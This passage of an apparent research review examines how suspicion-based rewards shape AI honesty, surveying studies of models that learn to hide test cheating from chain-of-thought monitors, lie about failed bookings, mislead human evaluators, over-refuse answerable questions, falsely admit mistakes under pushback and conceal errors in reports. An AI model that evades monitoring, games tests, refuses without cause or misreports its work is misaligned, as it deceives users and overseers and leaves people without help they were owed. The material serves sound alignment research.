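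Yan and Hewitt made the models' reasoning candid again without improving their behaviour much. They had a language model work out from past training records what the reward favoured, then retrained the models with that description in half of the prompts. The monitor's catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, while the average rate of cheating fell only from 87% to 79%. On the response-comparison task, the monitor also flagged more of the correctly trained models' reasoning than before.

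Suspicion probably caused nearly all of the concealment in OpenAI's experiment, since the comparison agent remained easy to catch. The same seems true of Anwar and colleagues' coding task. In their other two tasks, and in all of Yan and Hewitt's, ordinary rewards were enough to produce reasoning from which the monitor could learn little. The difference may partly be in how much thought the cheating takes. An agent can give a negative number or write too many words without planning it, so it can still cheat while its reasoning stays on the official task. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's penalised agent also managed to edit tests without reasoning about it openly.

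The experiments also differ in ways that make their effect sizes hard to compare. Anwar and colleagues first trained their coding agent on examples of cheating and gave their maths agent hints about the loophole, to make sure both would find it. Yan and Hewitt chose rewards that made cheating almost unavoidable. Neither group reports how often ordinary training rewards would have the same effect.

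### When staying close to the starting model hides cheating

A KL penalty may not be a reliable safeguard, although a larger one made the models in the lie-detector experiments more honest. In June 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute reported preliminary results in which a KL penalty was associated with less faithful reasoning. The team called reasoning unfaithful when it didn't match the output, as when a model cheats without mentioning it.

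The team told open models about loopholes in a set of coding tasks and asked them not to use them. The models could honestly solve fewer than 2% of the tasks, and they learned to cheat during training with or without a KL penalty. In three repetitions with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. The reasoning of a Qwen model of the same size was often unfaithful without the penalty and almost always unfaithful with it. Applying the penalty to the final code but not the reasoning roughly halved the unfaithfulness in the setting the team tested. An AI judge decided which reasoning counted as unfaithful, so some labels may be wrong.

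A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the starting model openly plans a cheat in one attempt in 1,000 and carries out 90% of those plans. When its reasoning is ordinary, it still cheats in 0.5% of attempts. Open cheats then make up 0.09% of all attempts, and quiet cheats, which follow ordinary reasoning, make up 0.50%, so about 85% of cheats are quiet. If the reward favours all cheats equally, the reweighting formula keeps that share at 85% however common cheating becomes. A model that always cheats quietly has a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats from the starting model, compared with about 7.0 for one that always cheats openly, because quiet cheating requires little change to the reasoning.

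This fits the lie-detector result reasonably well. A KL penalty favours whatever rewarded behaviour is closest to what the starting model already does, which in DolusChat was usually telling the truth. In the Institute's runs, the reward for cheating outweighed the penalty for changing the code, but there was no reward for changing the reasoning to match. The penalty would have protected honesty there only if it had been large enough to prevent the cheating.

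Removing the KL penalty doesn't guarantee candour. Without it, many policies earn the maximum reward, and the formula no longer determines whether a model cheats openly or quietly. Yan and Hewitt describe a training objective with no KL penalty, yet the monitor still learned little from their models' reasoning. In the Institute's runs, deducting 0.5 points for reasoning that didn't match the output did work, though a successful cheat earned 4 points. Like the bonus for leading a monitor to the right verdict, the deduction meant that a hidden cheat scored lower than an admitted one. The team didn't know whether optimising for faithfulness in this way would make the reasoning less reliable for monitoring.

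### Vetoing outputs instead

A developer can avoid penalising the reasoning by having an AI judge examine only the outputs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

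The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. They tried several kinds of veto, including one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Harm often fell, though no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto could stop the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. It suggested that someone worried about the subtitles at a film festival try a short film before buying a weekend pass, without mentioning the booking error.

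Deception as defined here may well have fallen, because the advice needn't contain anything false. But the advice still kept the user from learning about the error, and Williams and colleagues think it would be harder to detect than the lie. As with SOLiD, the underlying reward favoured misleading answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion.

### Where practice stands

In 2025, OpenAI advised against strong pressure on the chain of thought and recommended that, if users need to see the reasoning, they be shown a cleaned-up summary written by another model. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect a monitor's ability to use the reasoning. Some pressures are easy to overlook. Baker and colleagues point out that fixing only the loopholes a monitor finds may gradually favour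 cheats the monitor misses, and that penalising long reasoning may push some of it out of the text.

Early evidence from large training runs was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two of the company's frontier runs and found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced what monitors could learn from the models' reasoning.

Developers can grade a model's reasoning by accident even when they try to avoid it. In a May 2026 announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI said that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning but had discovered a limited amount of accidental grading that affected released models. It said it had fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside assessment,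 *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the usefulness of the chain of thought "a core goal of the research program". But Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company says these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports decreases in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

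None of this shows that a suspicion penalty caused the decline. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly and could let a model reason more without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about the technique's effect on Astra than about other companies taking it further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

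OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors relied on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra writing down less that would incriminate it. Checks on what the agent did, like the restored tests in Baker and colleagues' experiment, would help to show how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

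## Hedging when wrong answers are punished

A model can also avoid suspicion by claiming less. It can say it doesn't know, attach a warning to every claim, or leave out the details most likely to be wrong. Such hedging is warranted when it matches the model's uncertainty, but blanket hedging extends to questions the model could answer well. A suspicion penalty can encourage either kind of hedging or discourage both, depending on which answers raters distrust.

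### When "I don't know" pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% confident if c is 1, more than 75% if c is 3, and more than 90% if c is 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating such a threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The instructions would be to answer only if confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Under plain right-or-wrong marking, a guess can gain points but never lose any. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed were marked that way and gave no credit for "I don't know".

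Now suppose the rater also suspects abstentions, perhaps because a refusal looks like an attempt to hide something, and charges s for each one. Answering then pays when

p > (c − s) / (1 + c)

With c at 3, the threshold falls from 75% when s is 0 to 50% when s is 1, and to zero when s is 3, where even a wild guess is no worse than admitting ignorance. The same distrust can therefore cause hedging when directed at claims or overconfidence when directed at expressions of doubt.

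Both formulas assume that the rater knows which answers are wrong. A rater who can only suspect will sometimes flag right answers and miss wrong ones. Suppose that an unflagged answer earns 1, a flagged one costs c, and an abstention earns 0. If the rater flags a share T of wrong answers and a share F of right ones, answering pays when

p > (T − 1/(1 + c)) / (T − F)

If raters flagged wrong and right answers as often as Bond and DePaulo's participants flagged lies and truths (about 48% and 39%), answering would always have a higher expected reward than abstaining when the penalty c was below about 1.1, and always a lower one when c was above about 1.6. The model's confidence would matter only in the narrow range between. So an unskilled but suspicious rater will mostly train the model either to always answer or to never answer, and a small change in the penalty can switch it from one to the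 other.

### Raters who distrust doubt

Studies from 2023 and 2024 suggest that answers expressing doubt score lower in ordinary ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error, and considerably more than a factual mistake.

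The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more assertive.

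Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that an open reward model also penalized hedging. They had it score questions about capital cities paired with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean the plain one wins more than 99% of comparisons.

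The human preference data behind that reward model showed a much smaller bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Part of this bias could be reasonable, since a rater who marks hedges down will sometimes be marking down worse answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested chatbots on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confidently worded ones 53%.

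That explanation can't account for the results of Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached random confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was one that the dataset marked as worse. They then fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary training, this cut a Llama 3 model's calibration error on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. (Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model claims to be and how often it is right.)

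AI judges had a similar bias. According to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), every judge tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark answers down for stating how certain they were, especially when they expressed doubt. These judges and reward models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Much of the later work sets explicit penalties for wrong answers and abstentions instead of looking at raters' preferences.

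### Setting a price on abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset using retrieved documents. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. The reward for abstaining varied between runs, which makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the formula. In the table below, the thresholds come from the formula, and the other columns show what the models did on test questions.

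| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model that received the same penalty for abstaining as for a mistake almost never abstained, and it was wrong twice as often as the model that received no penalty for abstaining.

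The sizes of the changes also fit the formula reasonably well. Between rewards of −1 and −0.5, the model gave up 2.6 points of right answers and 12.6 points of wrong ones, so about 17% of the answers it stopped giving were right. Under the formula, its confidence in those answers should have been between 0 and 25%. Between 0 and +0.5, about 63% were right, within the predicted range of 50 to 75%. Between −0.5 and 0, the result doesn't fit, since only 13% were right and the predicted range was 25 to 50%. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they give only a rough check.

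All these runs punished answers that an AI judge marked wrong against a known correct answer, so they measure error, which includes honest mistakes as well as deception. Wei and colleagues also didn't measure whether the remaining errors were harder to spot. They may well be, since a model that follows a 75% threshold makes only mistakes it was fairly sure about, and readers can't find those by looking for signs of doubt.

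The model's caution carried over sensibly to other questions. After training only on CRAG, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, its wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On GSM8K, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

R-Tuning, a method that uses no penalty, produced blanket hedging on the same maths problems. It trains the model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on questions that it failed to answer correctly in all 256 attempts. The original model had solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, but the trained model abstained on 91.3% of them, so it must have abstained on at least 89% of the problems that the original had solved. As with the cautious template in the lie-detector experiments, its hedging depended little on the question.

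### How a penalty can end in silence

Penalties can also produce a model that refuses everything. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A wrong answer scored −1, and the reward for "I don't know" ranged from −0.5 to 0.3. As this reward rose, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from never abstaining to abstaining on 41% of questions, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 60.6% to 48.0%. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on 78% of questions when the reward was 0 and on all of them when it was 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

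According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), this kind of collapse can happen only if answering every question earns less on average than abstaining. Jha and colleagues' results fit this condition. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of questions right, so answering all of them would have earned about −0.06 on average, less than an abstention reward of 0 or 0.3. Qwen got 67.5% right and would have earned 0.35, just above the highest abstention reward.

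In the simplest version of the analysis, the model answers with a probability σ that depends partly on a setting shared by all questions. If most answers lose points, training lowers the shared setting, and the model becomes less likely to answer even the questions it can solve. Each adjustment is proportional to

σ(1 − σ)

which is close to zero once the model hardly ever answers. The reward for answering the easy questions then has almost no effect. The same factor multiplies the pull of the KL penalty, so that pull fades as well. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative number towards zero. On a training chart, this looks like progress.

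Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in real language models, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions they could still solve. But meeting the condition about average reward doesn't guarantee a collapse. Wei and colleagues' Llama model answered only 40.1% of CRAG questions correctly without retrieved documents, and it still attempted 55% of them after training.

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, adds another problem because it divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, abstains in seven and answers in one. After the division, the answer scores +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty c. A developer might set c to 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident, but when answers are this rare, the effective threshold is 50%.

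Researchers have since tried to correct excessive refusals during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for refusing when a search agent refuses more often than its estimated ability would justify. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in models that work with images, which exploit unequal rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests.

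### Rewarding accurate confidence

An alternative is to make the model always answer and state its confidence q. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to do this with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to an honest probability. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses one called the Brier score. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

Y − (q − Y)²

If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average score is p² − (q − p)². It therefore does best by stating p. Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

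*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this reward by averaging a threshold-based reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty trains the model for one threshold, but if the model states its confidence, a developer can choose any threshold after training. Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which improved accuracy and calibration in their experiments while the model answered more questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to meet different confidence targets without a separate decision system.

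A proper scoring rule works only if the developer knows whether the answer was right. If a suspicious rater's verdict replaces Y, the model scores best by stating the chance that the rater will believe the answer. With flag rates like those of Bond and DePaulo's participants, a model that was 90% sure of an answer would score best by claiming about 60%, and one that was 10% sure by claiming about 53%. Its stated confidence would be well calibrated to the rater's verdicts but would reveal very little about whether the answer was right.

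### Safe statements that don't help

In longer answers, a model can avoid errors without saying "I don't know" by choosing claims that are easy to get right. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested a reward for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the answers contained more supported claims. Yet the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, partly because some of the added facts were less relevant.

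An extra reward for detail made this worse, and the win rate fell to 36.9%. The answers included more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. When the researchers instead combined the precision reward with one for relevance, the win rate rose to 54.4% and precision was still 23.1 points higher than before training.

A suspicion penalty could also teach an agent to hedge if specific claims are flagged more often than general ones. The agent might describe its testing procedure accurately and at length but say little about the results. It would then make fewer false statements and more true ones, so both counts would improve.

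### Telling warranted hedging from blanket hedging

Accuracy on answered questions can be misleading. When abstaining earned Granite nothing, its accuracy rose from 47% before training to 71% after, but it had stopped answering most of the questions. It answered about 21 in every hundred and got 15 of them right.

Calibration error also needs to be paired with a measure of how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right. Leng and colleagues also report this second measure, which would expose such a model. The usual statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

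Neither measure shows how often a model withholds answers that it knows. A developer can test this by asking the trained model each question many times without letting it abstain, counting the questions it gets right nearly every time as known, and then checking how many of those it declines in normal use. The developer needs to test the trained model, not just the original, because training might have destroyed some of the knowledge, and needs to repeat each question because a single right answer may be luck. For example, on four-option questions, a model that knew only 29% of the answers and guessed the rest would match Granite's original score of 46.8%.

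### Whether withholding a known answer is deceptive

A model that says "I don't know" to a question it can answer nearly every time makes a false statement about its own knowledge. If it has the information to know that the statement is false, the reply counts as deception under the definition used here. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, so the reply counts even though the phrase is only a habit left over from training.

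The instructions can change what "I don't know" means, however. Jha and colleagues told their models to answer only if certain and otherwise to choose "I Don't Know". A model that is 80% sure and abstains is then telling the truth, because everyone involved understands the phrase to mean "not certain". This is another reason to state the threshold openly, as Kalai and colleagues propose. If the stated threshold is 75%, a model can honestly abstain at 60% confidence but not at 99%.

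One objection is that a model may not have the answer when it abstains. If a sum takes a page of reasoning and the model declines in its first sentence, it hasn't worked out the result, but it may still have information that it usually solves such sums. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' internal activations and their replies to direct questions carry signals about accuracy and uncertainty. If a model with that information said it couldn't solve the problem, the claim would be false even if it hadn't yet found the solution.

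General warnings are harder to classify. "This answer may contain mistakes" is true of almost any answer, but a reader who sees it for the first time may take it as a sign of particular doubt. Similarly, every statement in the guarded reply about the skipped test is true, but the user could easily infer that the agent doesn't know whether it skipped anything. A judge that looks only for direct contradictions would pass the reply, while one that counts misleading omissions might not. If most users would draw the false inference, the second judge's standard is closer to the definition of deception used here, and some of what the invented example counted as honest would have to be counted as deceptive.

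Training a model not to hedge can also make its answers misleading. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's replies to hard trivia questions. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. A plainly worded guess therefore suggests high confidence, even though the model's own estimate of its accuracy may be low.

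False confidence may also do more lasting damage than false doubt. In a trivia game with feedback after each round, Zhou and colleagues gave one group five confidently worded wrong answers and another group five doubtfully worded right answers, all within the first 20 rounds. In rounds where the wording was a reliable guide, the first group averaged 86%, while the second reached 98% in its later rounds, matching people who had never seen a misleading answer. The groups were small and the stakes were low, but people seemed to recover quickly from doubtful right answers and much less fully from confident wrong ones.

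## Admissions, disclosures and the appearance of candour

An agent can avoid suspicion by claiming less or by trying to look open. For example, it can paste in its whole log, apologise when a user doubts it, or admit a fault. If a rater finds this reassuring and doesn't check it, training may produce performed transparency, which is disclosure or admission that a model makes because it earns reward, regardless of whether it is accurate.

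### When the rater sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what an agent did. In their model, the rater sees a log, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the run by its expected value under that belief, G_obs. The run's true value is G, and J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs under a policy. If the same run always produces the same log and the developer has unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs.

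The rater can misjudge a run in either direction:

overestimation E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its J are both lower, meaning that the rater underrates the agent less but the agent's work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

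Their theorem takes a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J, and compares it with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that for any policy

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Either average overestimation is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or average underestimation is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. Deceptive inflation depends only on what the rater comes to believe, so it is broader than deception as defined here, and an agent can show it without stating anything false.

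One of the paper's examples quantifies the rater's suspicion. An agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, another software package. Success adds 10, a logged failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater dislikes concealment. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. A rater who sees that log believes with probability p_H that the agent hid a failure. This suspicion lowers the score of an agent that simply stopped by p_H(5 + r).

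Hiding errors looks better to the rater than logging them if

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r at 1, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who thinks concealment is 80% likely still rewards it. If CUDA installs successfully more than a third of the time, the best policy is to try installing it and log any errors. In that case suspicion works as intended, because a rater whose suspicion is above the threshold gets this policy.

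The result is different when the installation is unlikely to work. The table gives values for a 10% chance of success and r = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

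When suspicion rises from 50% to 90%, RLHF selects the agent that logs its errors instead of the one that hides them. This removes the concealment, but the agent now attempts an installation that will probably fail, only because stopping would look as if it had something to hide. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because an agent that stops always leaves the suspicious log, whereas one that hides its errors leaves it only when the attempt fails.

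In a second example, a successful installation of another package, NumPy, leaves no message unless the agent turns on verbose logging, which the rater dislikes. Suppose the installation works half the time and verbose logging lowers the score by 1. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent skips the installation and takes the credit. Below 30%, the agent installs the package and produces the long log to prove it. The quiet installation, which the rater would prefer, never scores best.

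Overjustification is wasteful but not dishonest, since what the agent reveals in both examples is true. If the main worry is deception, a suspicious rater is an improvement. The examples also depend on a rater whose suspicion doesn't adjust to the agent. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value.

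They tested these predictions with simulated raters, and the trained agents switched policies almost exactly where the formulas predicted. When they gave the learning algorithm a correct model of the rater's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case still left the right reward ambiguous.

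### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem with real evaluators. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. The programming reward was based only on the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

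Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
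| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

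The trained reading model supported its wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so flaws in the original reward probably caused the problem.

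Errors clearly became harder to see in the experiment, while their number stayed about the same. The role of suspicion is less clear. A rater who withholds approval from a doubtful answer is applying a suspicion penalty, but approval also reflects everything else the rater likes, and no run removed the suspicion while keeping the rest. Many of the wrong answers may also have been honest mistakes. A detector based on a model's activations could identify code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment.

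### Admitting mistakes that never happened

A model can admit to a mistake it didn't make when a user doubts its answer. In its 2023 study of sycophancy, Anthropic asked five assistants questions and then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. An admission from such a model is very weak evidence that its answer was wrong. If 20% of its answers are wrong, and it admits a mistake on all of those and on 98% of the right ones, an admission raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 20% to only 20.3%.

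More recent models behave less uniformly. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of them 2,310 scripted challenges each, on subjects such as health, law and history. The models apologised in 33% of their replies, but in 59% of those, or about one reply in five overall, they kept the original claim unchanged. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim least often, in 0.8% of replies, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so most often, in 40%.

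The model apologised after 22.5% of mild challenges and 42.4% of strong ones, such as "That's completely false". The challenges followed templates that ignored what the model had said, so a stronger challenge was no better evidence that the model was at fault. About 96% of its first answers to factual questions were correct. An apology alone may convey nothing false, since it can express regret for a misunderstanding, but a user might take it to mean that the model has reconsidered.

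Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of doubt in a challenge from the effect of any information it contains, using mostly small open models. Saying only "I think that's wrong" could make a model drop a right answer but almost never led it to correct a wrong one. Stating a particular answer had far more influence, whether that answer was right or wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 81 wrong answers when asked again. Asking repeatedly fixed two of them, while supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

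All these tests put the doubt in the prompt, whereas a suspicion penalty normally affects only the reward. Both can happen at once if raters score conversations in which a user expresses doubt. Raters who prefer the assistant to back down would then teach it to admit mistakes when someone doubts it, rather than when it has made one.

### Which reports earn the reward

Suppose an agent has finished its work and must report whether it skipped any tests. One rater compares the report with the agent's log and rewards the agent if they match. A second never looks at the log but is reassured by any admission. A third becomes warier after an admission, like the rater in the original skipped-test example. The table shows which raters would reward each report.

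| | Report admits a fault | Report admits no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skipped a test | Checking rater, reassured rater | Wary rater |
| Agent skipped nothing | Reassured rater | Checking rater, wary rater |

Only a rater who checks what the agent did gives rewards that depend on it. A rater who is reassured by confessions teaches the agent to confess every time, and one who is made wary by them teaches it never to confess, although both may believe they are encouraging honesty.

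A developer who can't afford to check every report can check a share k of them at random. Suppose a checked report earns 1 if it is accurate and loses c if it isn't. The reassured rater scores the rest, paying 1 for an admission and nothing otherwise. An agent that skipped nothing earns k on average by saying so and (1 − k) − ck by confessing anyway. The truth earns more if

k > 1 / (2 + c)

With no deduction for inaccuracy, the developer must check more than half of the reports. If the deduction, c, is 8, checking just over 10% is enough. If the wary rater scores the unchecked reports, the same threshold applies to an agent that did skip a test.

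Some reports neither admit nor deny a violation. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule in realistic office and coding work. The sample included 99 such reports from five of the models that broke rules most often. Of these, 44 falsely claimed that the agent had complied, and 35 described what it had done without calling it a violation. Only 18 disclosed the violation, 12 of them with a justification, and the remaining two reports left it out. A developer who wants to reward admissions has to decide whether to count the 35 descriptions, which contain the facts but leave the reader to notice the violation.

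### Separating the confession from the task

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they rewarded the confession's honesty separately from task performance.

A small calculation shows why the separation matters. Suppose an agent cheats on some tests and earns 1 for passing them. An honest confession earns h, and a false denial has a probability d of passing as honest and earning h as well. If the task's grader reads the confession and withdraws the point for cheating, confessing earns h while denying earns 1 + dh. Honesty then pays only if

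h(1 − d) > 1

If the confession can't affect the task score, confessing earns 1 + h and denying still earns 1 + dh. Confessing now earns more whenever a denial has any chance of failing, however small h is.

The drawback is that the agent keeps the point it earned by cheating. The reward for confessing gives it no reason to cheat less, and its main answer may still mislead anyone who doesn't read the confession. The confession also needs a judge. If that judge usually can't tell whether the agent cheated, d is close to 1 and the agent gains little by confessing.

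*Split Personality Training* describes the resulting false negative rates as low, meaning that the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. But a model that confessed after every task would have no false negatives either, so the rate of false confessions matters just as much for judging whether the confessions were accurate.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could affect how well the model performs its task. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting an honest persona into an adapter, a small set of added weights, and switching the adapter off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't harm the main model's work or make its answers more honest.

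Later training may also undo a habit of disclosure. In a controlled reporting task, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that disclosure of failures was unstable under reinforcement learning. The study isn't meant to show how common this is in deployed models.

### Learning to report faults from examples

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors by having it imitate examples. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, a user then asks whether the answer was true and the assistant replies accurately, so the examples cover both accurate cells of the table equally. The model also learned to give the wrong answers itself. When it learned only to admit errors that someone else had written into the conversation, the effect on other tasks largely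 disappeared.

The researchers tested the model on much longer tasks in which its instructions contained a secret objective. In one, it had to book flights for a conference but use only American Airlines, even when this cost far more, and tell nobody. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

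So the habit of making accurate admissions carried over from trivia questions to a very different situation. But the trained model still pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before. Training also reduced how often it followed its developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%. Some of its candour may therefore come from ignoring the order to keep quiet, though Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause.

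Another of their experiments complicates the idea of checking admissions against the facts. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. When the training data had the model admit that this answer was false, which was correct but contrary to what it apparently believed, most of the benefit on secret objectives disappeared. When the data instead had the model insist that the answer was true, much of the benefit returned.

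This suggests that a developer should check a model's report against the information the model had, not just against the truth. If a rater correctly suspects an error and rewards the model for admitting it, but the model could not have detected the error, the model learns to say something it doesn't believe. For the skipped test, the agent's own log is a good standard because the agent could have consulted it.

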